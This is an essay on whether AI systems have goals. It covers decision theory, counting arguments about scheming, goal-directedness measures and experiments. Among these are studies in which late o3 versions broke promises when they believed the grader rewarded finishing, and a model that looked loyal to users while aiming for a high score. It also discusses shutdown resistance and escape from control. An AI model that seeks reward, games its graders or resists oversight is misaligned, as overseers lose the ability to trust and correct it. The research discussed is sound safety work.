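People who study the risks of advanced AI rely on goals as a theoretical entity. Many of them expect a capable system to pursue some outcome, to resist shutdown because that would prevent the outcome, and perhaps to hide its intentions. Nobody observes such a goal directly. Researchers can see what a system does and read the billions of numbers inside it, but the numbers are unlabelled. They infer a goal because it would explain the behaviour, or because a theory implies that systems of that kind have one.

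Older programs required less inference about their goals. The programmers of a traditional chess engine, for example, write down how it should score a position, and anyone can look up the rule. A neural network acquires its abilities through training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to improve its results. In reinforcement learning, these adjustments make behaviour that earns a high score, or reward, more likely. The programmers choose the reward, but not what the network comes to pursue, if it pursues anything. In 2019 the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggested that a trained network might contain a search process with its own objective, different from the one its programmers intended.

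### What the utility theorem proves

An older reason for expecting goals comes from decision theory. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Their theorem, in its modern form, puts four conditions on an agent's preferences:

1. Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
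2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
4. Its preference between A and B stays the same if each is mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery.

If the preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

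p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale. To find it, give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. The utility of anything in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that thing for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst.

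Agents whose preferences break the conditions of expected utility theory can lose out. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would keep paying a penny to swap one drink for another until the money ran out. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving AI systems would remove such weaknesses and so come to behave like maximisers of expected utility.

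Even if he was right, the theorem shows only that some utility function would fit the system's choices, not that the system contains one. Imagine two robots that must choose between a half-full battery for certain and a gamble on a full battery or an empty one. The first robot stores the numbers 1, 0.65 and 0 for full, half-full and empty, multiplies them by the probabilities and picks the option with the higher total. The second has a table with one row for each chance of a full battery from 10 to 90 per cent, in steps of 10. The rows up to 60 per cent read "take the half" and the others read "gamble". The two robots make the same nine choices, but the second stores no value for any battery. Its choices don't determine an exact value for the half-full battery either, since any utility between 0.6 and 0.7 would fit them.

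The robots respond differently when an engineer alters them. Changing 0.65 to 0.25 in the first robot immediately makes it bolder in every choice, but the engineer has to rewrite four rows to get the same result from the second.

Without some limit on what counts as an outcome, saying that a system maximises a utility function rules out no behaviour. One can assign a utility of 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else, so even a stone maximises a utility function by lying where it is.

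### Three claims about goals

The statement that an AI system has a goal can therefore mean at least three things:

- A stored goal is a distinct part of the network that represents an outcome and steers the rest. Changing that part should redirect the system but leave its skills intact, as with the first robot.
- A goal may instead be a real pattern in behaviour. No single part has to contain it, but the assumption that the system pursues a certain outcome predicts what it will do in new situations, and does so better than rival assumptions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a view of this kind.
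- A goal may be only a convenient description, a way of summarising behaviour that people have already seen. Other summaries would do as well, and nothing about the system makes one of them correct.

Researchers can look for a stored goal by altering the network, and for a real pattern in the system's behaviour by testing predictions in unfamiliar conditions. If several descriptions of the system's goals keep fitting its behaviour equally well however the conditions change, that favours the view that goals are only convenient descriptions.

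### The attack on goal realism

Much of the theoretical debate has been about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a "counting argument" for expecting it. According to this argument, an honest system needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well would help it reach that goal. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training should be expected to produce a schemer.

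In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered with a parallel argument about arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 9,999. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add such pairs using only 992 examples. A function that gets those examples right can give any answers to the other 99,999,008 problems, and almost all such functions get most of them wrong. Judging by that count, the network should have failed on new problems, but networks trained this way do learn to add. Networks that fail on new problems do exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced image classifiers that scored nearly perfectly in training but less than 53 per cent on new examples, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training produced a nearby network that scored 98.5 per cent.

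Belrose and Pope traced the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying the rule only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. Counting goals would then make sense if an AI had a "goal slot", whose contents determined what the rest of the system worked towards. Belrose and Pope called the view that goals are fundamental in this way "goal realism". They favoured "goal reductionism", the view that a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, which people may then describe as the pursuit of a goal.

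They doubted goal slots for two main reasons. First, a system able to pursue any goal at all has to keep information and skills that its actual task never requires. Second, a stored objective may not describe what a system does. They imagined a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given enough proposals, the program might pick a plan to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That plan would exploit quirks in the ratings, but the planner would not start blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. The system stores an objective, yet someone who assumed it wanted to avoid lawsuits would predict its behaviour badly. So evidence that a system stores a goal is not automatically evidence that it behaves as if it had that goal.

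In one of several replies, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had co-written the 2019 paper, argued that one should count the programs that produce a behaviour, not the behaviours. If every program is 20 bits long, a behaviour that takes 10 bits to specify leaves 10 bits free, so 1,024 (2¹⁰) programs produce it. A behaviour that takes 18 bits leaves 2 free, so only 4 programs produce it. Simple behaviours therefore have far more programs, and this count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. The argument answers the parallel with arithmetic, but it makes the case for scheming depend on whether scheming is simple for a neural network, and nobody has a good measure of that.

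Another reply is that training favours compact general-purpose search. A chess player can't memorise a move for every position, but a short procedure that looks ahead and compares results can handle them all. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) argued that a network may learn such a procedure if its task is varied enough and training favours simpler solutions. The procedure would need a standard for comparing results, and that standard would be a stored goal. The argument is plausible for tasks that require planning, but search takes many steps and a network has limited time for each answer. Training might therefore produce a collection of quick habits instead, even if they take more space. A network could also use search for some tasks and habits for others, with no single standard governing everything it does.

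Critics also pointed out that people pursue long-term goals and sometimes deceive others to achieve them, although nobody has found a goal slot in a brain. An AI without a goal slot could therefore still scheme. Belrose and Pope nevertheless put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Finding a flaw in an argument for scheming doesn't make scheming unlikely. An estimate that low needs strong evidence that training works against scheming, which Belrose and Pope discussed only briefly.

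Experiments with simple agents gave both sides some evidence. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. But placing the coin at random in a few per cent of training levels prevented this. The goal an agent appears to learn is also not random. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks, tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and reported that salient features drove their behaviour.

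### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness

One way to test for a real pattern is to ask how well a goal predicts an agent's choices. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed such a measure, using a mouse in a maze that may or may not be after some cheese. Suppose that the mouse takes the turning towards the cheese nine times out of ten. Someone who knows this gains, on average,

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

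of information about each turn, compared with someone who guesses. A mouse that always turned towards the cheese would score 1, and one that wandered at random would score 0.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. In one of their extreme cases, a black hole lies at the end of every path, so a mouse moving at random does as well as one determined to reach it. MacDermott's measure may already deal with this, because it scores any goal that the agent's choices can't affect as zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting a goal depends on how the model is set up.

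Their objection about detail is more serious. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, protein or relief from hunger. In the original maze, all of these goals predict the same turns and get the same score. An experimenter can separate some of them by swapping the cheese for another food, but there is always a finer distinction left to test. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots.

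Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the cheese. If one turns away, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff, which depends on what the first expects the second to do. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of junctions. If each mouse has two choices at each of ten junctions, the pair can act in 4¹⁰ ways, or about a million. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

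Looking inside the network doesn't avoid these difficulties. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained classifiers to identify from a network's internal activity whether it had been trained with sparse or frequent rewards, taking sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. Such a classifier can't distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. They show that there is no single correct list of an agent's goals. But once a researcher specifies a goal and a set of situations, there is a fact about how well that goal predicts the agent's behaviour, just as a train has a definite speed relative to the ground. Their argument therefore counts more against the idea that an agent stores a precise goal than against the idea that its behaviour has real patterns.

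### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with a search for internal evidence. They instructed GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, to reach a marked square in a grid with walls, one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and the model could see each whole grid.

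The model made the best available move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The hypothesis that the model was trying to reach the marked square predicts most of what it did, though an association between keys and progress, perhaps learned from text about games, seems to have interfered.

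The team then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even on the largest grids. A different probe predicted the next move with 66 per cent accuracy after the model had reasoned in words, against 25 per cent for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

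Arghal and colleagues suggest that some mistakes came from a faulty internal map rather than the lack of a goal. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in open space two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so many wrong moves would fit a misplaced goal by chance. Overall, the reconstructed maps also explained only about 83 per cent of the model's moves, compared with about 87 per cent for the real grids.

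The probes found information about where the goal was, but they did not identify a part of the network that makes the model pursue it. The goal came from the researchers' instructions. To test whether the location information affected the model's choices, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was elsewhere. The choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once and at certain points in the text. The experiment supports a real pattern within one simple task, but leaves open whether the network has a stored goal.

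### Whether models seek reward

In the maze, the model's intended goal was known. It is harder to discover a goal that nobody intended. A model that tries to do what its developers want behaves identically to one that tries to get high scores from the grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model was guided mainly by its grader or by its developer's leaders by changing what it believed about them. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. The first set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who value honesty. The second set reversed these preferences. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only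 by breaking an explicit promise. A model guided mainly by the grader should break the promise more often after training on the first set, and one guided mainly by the leaders' wishes should do so more often after training on the second.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training:

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference, points |
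|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The same trend appeared even in trivial matters, such as whether code should use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' choices changed much less. The team also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

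The researchers had good reason not to simply state the grader's preference in the instructions, because models sometimes recognised such a statement as a test. One model sided with the users because it expected the graders to reward that, so it would have looked loyal to the users while doing what it thought would score well.

This is the best evidence so far that an unintended goal can be a real pattern. The two hypotheses predicted opposite results in a situation the researchers had created to test them, and for late o3 the grader hypothesis was clearly right. Someone who regards goals as merely convenient descriptions would have to explain why one description did so much better. But the experiment measured only behaviour, so it didn't locate a stored goal. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does to some degree in some kinds of situation. Their method also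 doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, which matters a great deal for predicting what the model would do if nobody were grading it.

The pattern may also not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. One failed attempt on a different model doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

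### Which traits spread in training

Some researchers have tried to explain such patterns without first deciding what a goal is. They ask which traits become more common during training, much as biologists do for inherited traits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. If changes from other causes are left out, it states that

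change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄,

where z is the trait, w is how strongly training favours each answer, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to be favoured.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20 per cent of its answers, and training gives those answers a weight of 1.2 and the rest a weight of 1. The average weight is 1.04 and the covariance between the trait and the weight is 0.032, so the share rises by about 3 percentage points. If the same advantage persisted for ten rounds, the share would reach about 61 per cent. The trait can become more common without causing the success, because it tends to accompany whatever earns the reward.

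In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations introduce a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and check it against several reinforcement learning set-ups. Another work, *Physics of RL*, uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit that helps in one environment out of a hundred is reinforced only there, while reasoning about what will score well can help in all of them. In the model, enough variety makes such reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first.

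These results would help to explain why late versions of o3 sided with the grader more than early ones. They concern how often a trait appears, and the mathematics is the same whether the trait comes from a stored goal or from many separate habits, so they are evidence about real patterns. They also give researchers a quantity to measure during training, which arguments from counting possible goals did not.

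### Whether agency is a natural kind

People also disagree about whether agency is a natural kind, meaning a grouping that exists in the world and not only in how people classify things. Gold is a natural kind, so what chemists learn from one sample holds for the rest, whereas knowing that two things each weigh more than a kilogram tells us little else about them. If agency is like gold, what people know about goals in humans and animals, including their tendency to protect themselves and gather resources, should carry over to AI systems. Otherwise, each kind of system has to be studied separately.

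The argument that goals are a natural kind is that very different systems face the same problem. Anything that has to reach distant outcomes in varied conditions needs some way to represent the world and compare possible actions, and the maze experiment found signs of such a representation in a system trained mainly on text. However, the same model drifted towards useless keys. Reward-seeking also appears to depend on the model and the situation, whereas a person who wants something usually wants it in more than one setting.

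In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suspects that the current vocabulary for language models is holding research back. He suggests describing models in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations inside a system that influence its actions and may become active only in certain contexts. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it grab any rubbish it sees in front of it, but no general desire for tidiness. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others, so this vocabulary might fit how models develop better than talk of goals does. A goal could still turn out to be an especially broad and persistent pattern.

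Betley judges a vocabulary by whether it helps people understand, predict and control models. This standard is sensible for choosing what to study next, but meeting it doesn't show that the things named exist, since caloric was useful too. Cognitive patterns are also theoretical entities. To establish that they exist, researchers would need to find the computations involved and show that altering them changes behaviour as expected.

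## How far the record should lower confidence in theories of future AI

Some people who think about AI risk cite the discarded entities of science to argue that theories of future AI deserve much less confidence than their supporters give them. These theories rely on terms such as "goal", "agency" and "superintelligence", which may turn out to name nothing, as "phlogiston" did.

### The case for a discount

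AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers or users intend, is often compared to alchemy. Like alchemists, alignment researchers have a common aim but no shared science, and they disagree about which questions matter and what their basic terms mean. Some researchers accept the comparison and hope the field will at least find its own phlogiston, a mistaken but definite idea whose failure leads to a better one.

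The writer Alexey Guzey used the analogy to argue for optimism in *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*. An observer in 1700 could have dismissed alchemy after centuries of failure, while better equipment and more systematic study were turning it into chemistry. Guzey thought alignment had reached a similar point, because researchers had found a way to learn something about what a language model "believes" without people labelling the data. But he chose examples that succeeded, whereas astrology, which was also old and unsuccessful in 1700, never became a science.

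The AI alignment field has long known about the danger of empty explanations. The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Phlogiston*, last updated in 2009, refers readers to Yudkowsky's "Fake Causality". But knowing about the danger doesn't protect much against it. Lavoisier, for example, attacked phlogiston and then included caloric in his list of elements.

Another argument goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who held that people learn what causes what from experience, not by reasoning about ideas. Nobody has experience of a superintelligence, so on Hume's view nobody can work out what one would do from the concept alone. Hume also distrusted long chains of consequences. If an argument has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 per cent. Imprecise concepts make such arguments even less reliable,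 because a word can change its meaning between steps. For example, someone might show that a system has a "goal" in the sense that attributing one to it predicts its behaviour, and then conclude that it has a stored objective that it will defend against change.

There is also a selection effect. People who find the danger plausible may spend years refining arguments for it, while people who find it absurd mostly work on something else. A newcomer will then find better arguments for the danger than against it, whether or not it is real.

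In *But AI is Different*, AgentMa (2026) accuses believers in extreme risk of protecting their theory from evidence. When sceptics say that humans and chimpanzees are not strict optimisers, believers reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find something to optimise. When sceptics mention practical limits on self-improvement, believers reply that such a system would get round them. AgentMa calls the premise that AI is different "self-sealing" and blames it for well-informed people giving probabilities of disaster as far apart as 0.01 and 0.5. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable.

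This complaint is fair to some arguments, and much the same complaint applies to the phlogistonists who gave phlogiston whatever weight they needed. But evidence can bear on the premise. AgentMa wrote that current systems show no recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. If AI systems began to do most of the work of designing their successors, anyone who relied on that observation would have to reconsider. If AI systems still could not do this after many years of improvement in other skills, believers in the premise should become less confident.

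### Which claims have a record of prediction

The ether theory had a far better record than any theory about the goals of future AI. For example, Fresnel's formula for light in moving water agreed closely with Michelson and Morley's measurement. Since the ether theory was still wrong about its central entity, it would be odd to put more trust in a theory that has had no such successes.

Claims about how fast AI improves do have a numerical record. In his July 2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one system has ranked above the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record of prediction) on questions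 from prediction platforms. Alexander judged the best bots and the best people too close to tell apart, so the extrapolation was at least roughly right. Like Fresnel's formula without the ether, such extrapolations describe a pattern and involve no hidden entity.

Some claims about training also have quantitative support. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* kept the reward the same and varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it was correlated with good actions. The trait earned no reward itself, but it spread when it accompanied good actions and declined when it accompanied bad ones. The Price equation reproduced these changes exactly, but it is a mathematical identity that must hold once its quantities have been measured, so the exact agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

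Højmark and colleagues tested a riskier claim, that more reinforcement learning should produce more reward-seeking. Theorists had argued this on the grounds that paying attention to the grader is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward function. The trend across four versions of o3 was in the predicted direction, though the theory did not predict the size of the effect.

Instrumental convergence, the theory most closely connected with catastrophe, has a weaker record. Inoue (2026) summarizes it as the theory that highly advanced AI systems will pursue secondary goals such as self-preservation whatever their main objectives are. That summary does not specify how advanced a system must be or how often it would resist being switched off. So there is more reason to discount claims about the lasting goals of future systems than claims about their abilities or about what training rewards.

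### Why doubt is not reassurance

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody can foresee the results of radical technologies, just as nobody foresaw those of printing or fossil fuels when they were new. He thinks people should stop arguing themselves into fear of AI and press ahead. Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that "we have no idea what will happen" does not imply "it'll be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, and nobody should find that comforting. It would also be a mistake to list a hundred things the aliens might want and give the destruction of humanity a 1 per cent chance, because the items need not be equally likely.

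Cowen could instead appeal to a base rate, since no major invention has yet killed everyone. Alexander offers a rival one, that more intelligent species of human ancestor repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones. He doesn't rely on it, but uses it to show that choosing one comparison over the other requires an argument. *The technology bucket error* similarly denies that "all tech" is a valid class for forecasting the future.

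Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance is less convincing. He would give a statement nobody understands, such as "bloxors are greeblic", a probability of 50 per cent. But if "greeblic" is a colour, the same rule gives 50 per cent to each of three different colours, which is impossible if a bloxor can have only one. Alexander's estimate of a 33 per cent chance of human extinction from AI comes from his judgement of the particular arguments, not from this rule.

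Uncertainty also counts against theories that predict a calm future. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as "normal technology", which will change society as much as electricity did, but slowly. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because owners first had to redesign their factories. They openly assume that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for these patterns to hold. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a change can be gradual and still be unlike anything before it. A comment under the original version of *But AI is Different*, from an account that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent, makes the related point that putting AI into a familiar category takes as much confidence as removing it from one.

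To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They argued that chance sets a limit on accuracy that people already nearly reach. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60 per cent probability that AI would outperform most trained forecasters by the end of November 2026. The best bots and the best people are roughly level, so the prediction about teams has not yet failed, though the trend is against it. Alexander calls it a great test case and expects a decisive answer by about mid-2028.

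Few other near-term events will help decide between the two views. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) describe what the normal-technology view shares with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. Both sides expected AI to score near the maximum on existing tests by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. That outcome would support both theories equally.

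### How to calculate a discount

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a method for allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed. Let X be the event in question and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

An expert's argument gives the probability of an event only if the argument is sound. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the disaster. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

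The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose that some claim about future AI has a probability of 0.9 if the framework behind it is right and 0.2 if the framework is wrong, and that the framework has even odds of being right. The result is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The table shows what happens when the inputs change. The 0.9 stays the same throughout.

| Chance that the framework is right | Result if the claim has probability 0.05 without it | Result if 0.2 | Result if 0.6 |
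|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Reassuring arguments can change far more in proportion. Take Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1 per cent for spontaneous scheming, and treat it as the probability if their argument is sound. With a one in five chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10 per cent chance of scheming in that case, the total is about 2 per cent, or twenty times as high. (If they had already allowed for being wrong, this would discount their estimate twice. The same caution applies to the 0.9.)

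Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: whether its theory is adequate, whether the model that applies the theory is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For AI, the theory might be that capable systems pursue goals, and the model might be that a certain kind of training produces a certain kind of goal. If the theory has a 70 per cent chance of being adequate, the model 80 per cent given the theory, and the calculations a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the argument has about a 50 per cent chance of being sound. Someone can therefore be fairly confident in each part and still arrive at the 0.5 in the example.

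The history of science bears mainly on the first part. William Thomson, who was also sure that the ether existed, estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. Geologists now put its age at about 4.5 billion years. His calculation left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered, so rechecking his arithmetic and measurements would not have revealed the omission.

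The record can therefore justify keeping a theory's probability well below 1 when its main support is that it explains a lot and nobody can think of an alternative. It can't supply an exact number, for the same reasons that nobody can count Laudan's successes and failures. A theory also doesn't need to be true, only adequate for its purpose. Caloric was adequate for calculating the speed of sound but not for predicting the specific heat of an expanding gas. Theories about future AI have to be adequate for systems unlike any that people have tested, and the old theories tended to fail in new conditions.

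History can't help us estimate the other important input, the probability of the claim if the framework is wrong. The failure of the ether is no guide to how dangerous an AI system without goals would be. As the table shows, this input can matter as much as the probability that the framework is right, so someone who wants to lower confidence in the claim by a lot has to argue that the danger would be small if the framework is wrong.

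Confidence in a conclusion should fall less if a second, independent argument supports it. If each argument has an even chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is a quarter, and confidence rises from 0.55 to 0.725. But many arguments about AI risk rely on the concept of a goal, so they could all fail together.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of this kind because there is no useful class of past cases and no precise model to derive them from. They are right that the inputs are personal judgements, but the calculation still helps identify which judgement a disagreement depends on, as long as nobody treats the result as a measurement.

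### What would stand without "goal"

Wood still burned after chemists gave up phlogiston. Similarly, if researchers gave up the concept of a goal, it would still be true that late versions of o3 broke promises when they believed the grader would reward it. But physicists expected an ether wind only because they believed in the ether, and they never found one. An AI takeover is more like the ether wind than like burning, because nobody has seen one and the main reasons for expecting it are theoretical. It therefore matters which of those reasons depend on the concept of a goal.

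There is some reason to expect observed patterns to outlast the vocabulary used to describe them. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) argues that physicists have kept and refined the observable structure of their theories even when they abandoned the entities. This optimistic induction is compatible with the pessimistic one, which concerns the entities. But an apparent pattern can be an illusion. The French physicist Blondlot was convinced that he could reliably detect N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist. The failure to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3 is another reason to be careful about apparent patterns.

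Several claims about AI don't assume that AI systems have goals. One is that training makes the traits that accompany reward more common. Another is that a badly chosen score produces unwanted behaviour, as when a program that was supposed to race a boat learned to circle for ever, hitting the same targets for points. Narayanan and Kapoor, who use that example, also restate the fear of losing control without mentioning intelligence or goals, as the possibility that capabilities will keep growing and give AI systems enough power to escape human control. They expect capabilities to grow but think people can limit the power. Their opponents doubt this, and the two sides would still disagree if neither mentioned intelligence or goals.

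*Agency is not a natural kind*, a forum post, treats agency as a useful construct but accepts that AI could still be dangerous. In the comments, the post's author recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the atomic bomb project to treat enriched uranium like a mule trying to kick. Uranium has no goals, but too much of it in one place is deadly. The author adds that, unlike with uranium, describing AI as goal-directed may help make it so, because the descriptions may enter its training data. Another participant replies that companies have strong reasons to build systems that can run a business or trade shares on their own, whatever researchers call them.

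Instrumental convergence would survive only in part. Most long tasks go unfinished if someone switches the system off halfway, so training on them could favour habits that keep a system running. But a system made of separate habits might guard against interruption while writing software and ignore it elsewhere. Predicting that it would resist shutdown everywhere requires something in the system that persists from one situation to the next. For scheming, whatever replaced the goal would also have to last through training, stay hidden and later take control.

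The claim that capable systems must end up maximising a single utility function is doubtful even if goals are real. *Agency is not a natural kind* borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone may prefer being a good lawyer to being a bad one, and a good writer to a bad one, without having any preference between law and writing. If such a person refuses every trade that is not a definite improvement, no series of trades can leave them worse off, even though they don't rank all outcomes on one scale.

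Some concepts that people hope to use to make AI safe may also fail to match anything that can be precisely defined. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that everyday ideas of agency, manipulation and corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction) treat a person's free choices as uncaused. But even true information can change what someone wants, so it is hard to separate advice from manipulation. Everyday ideas about physics are also partly wrong, yet many of them correspond roughly to quantities that physicists can define. Nobody has found such definitions for manipulation or corrigibility, and there may be none. In that case, an instruction never to manipulate people would be as poorly defined as the goals it was meant to constrain.
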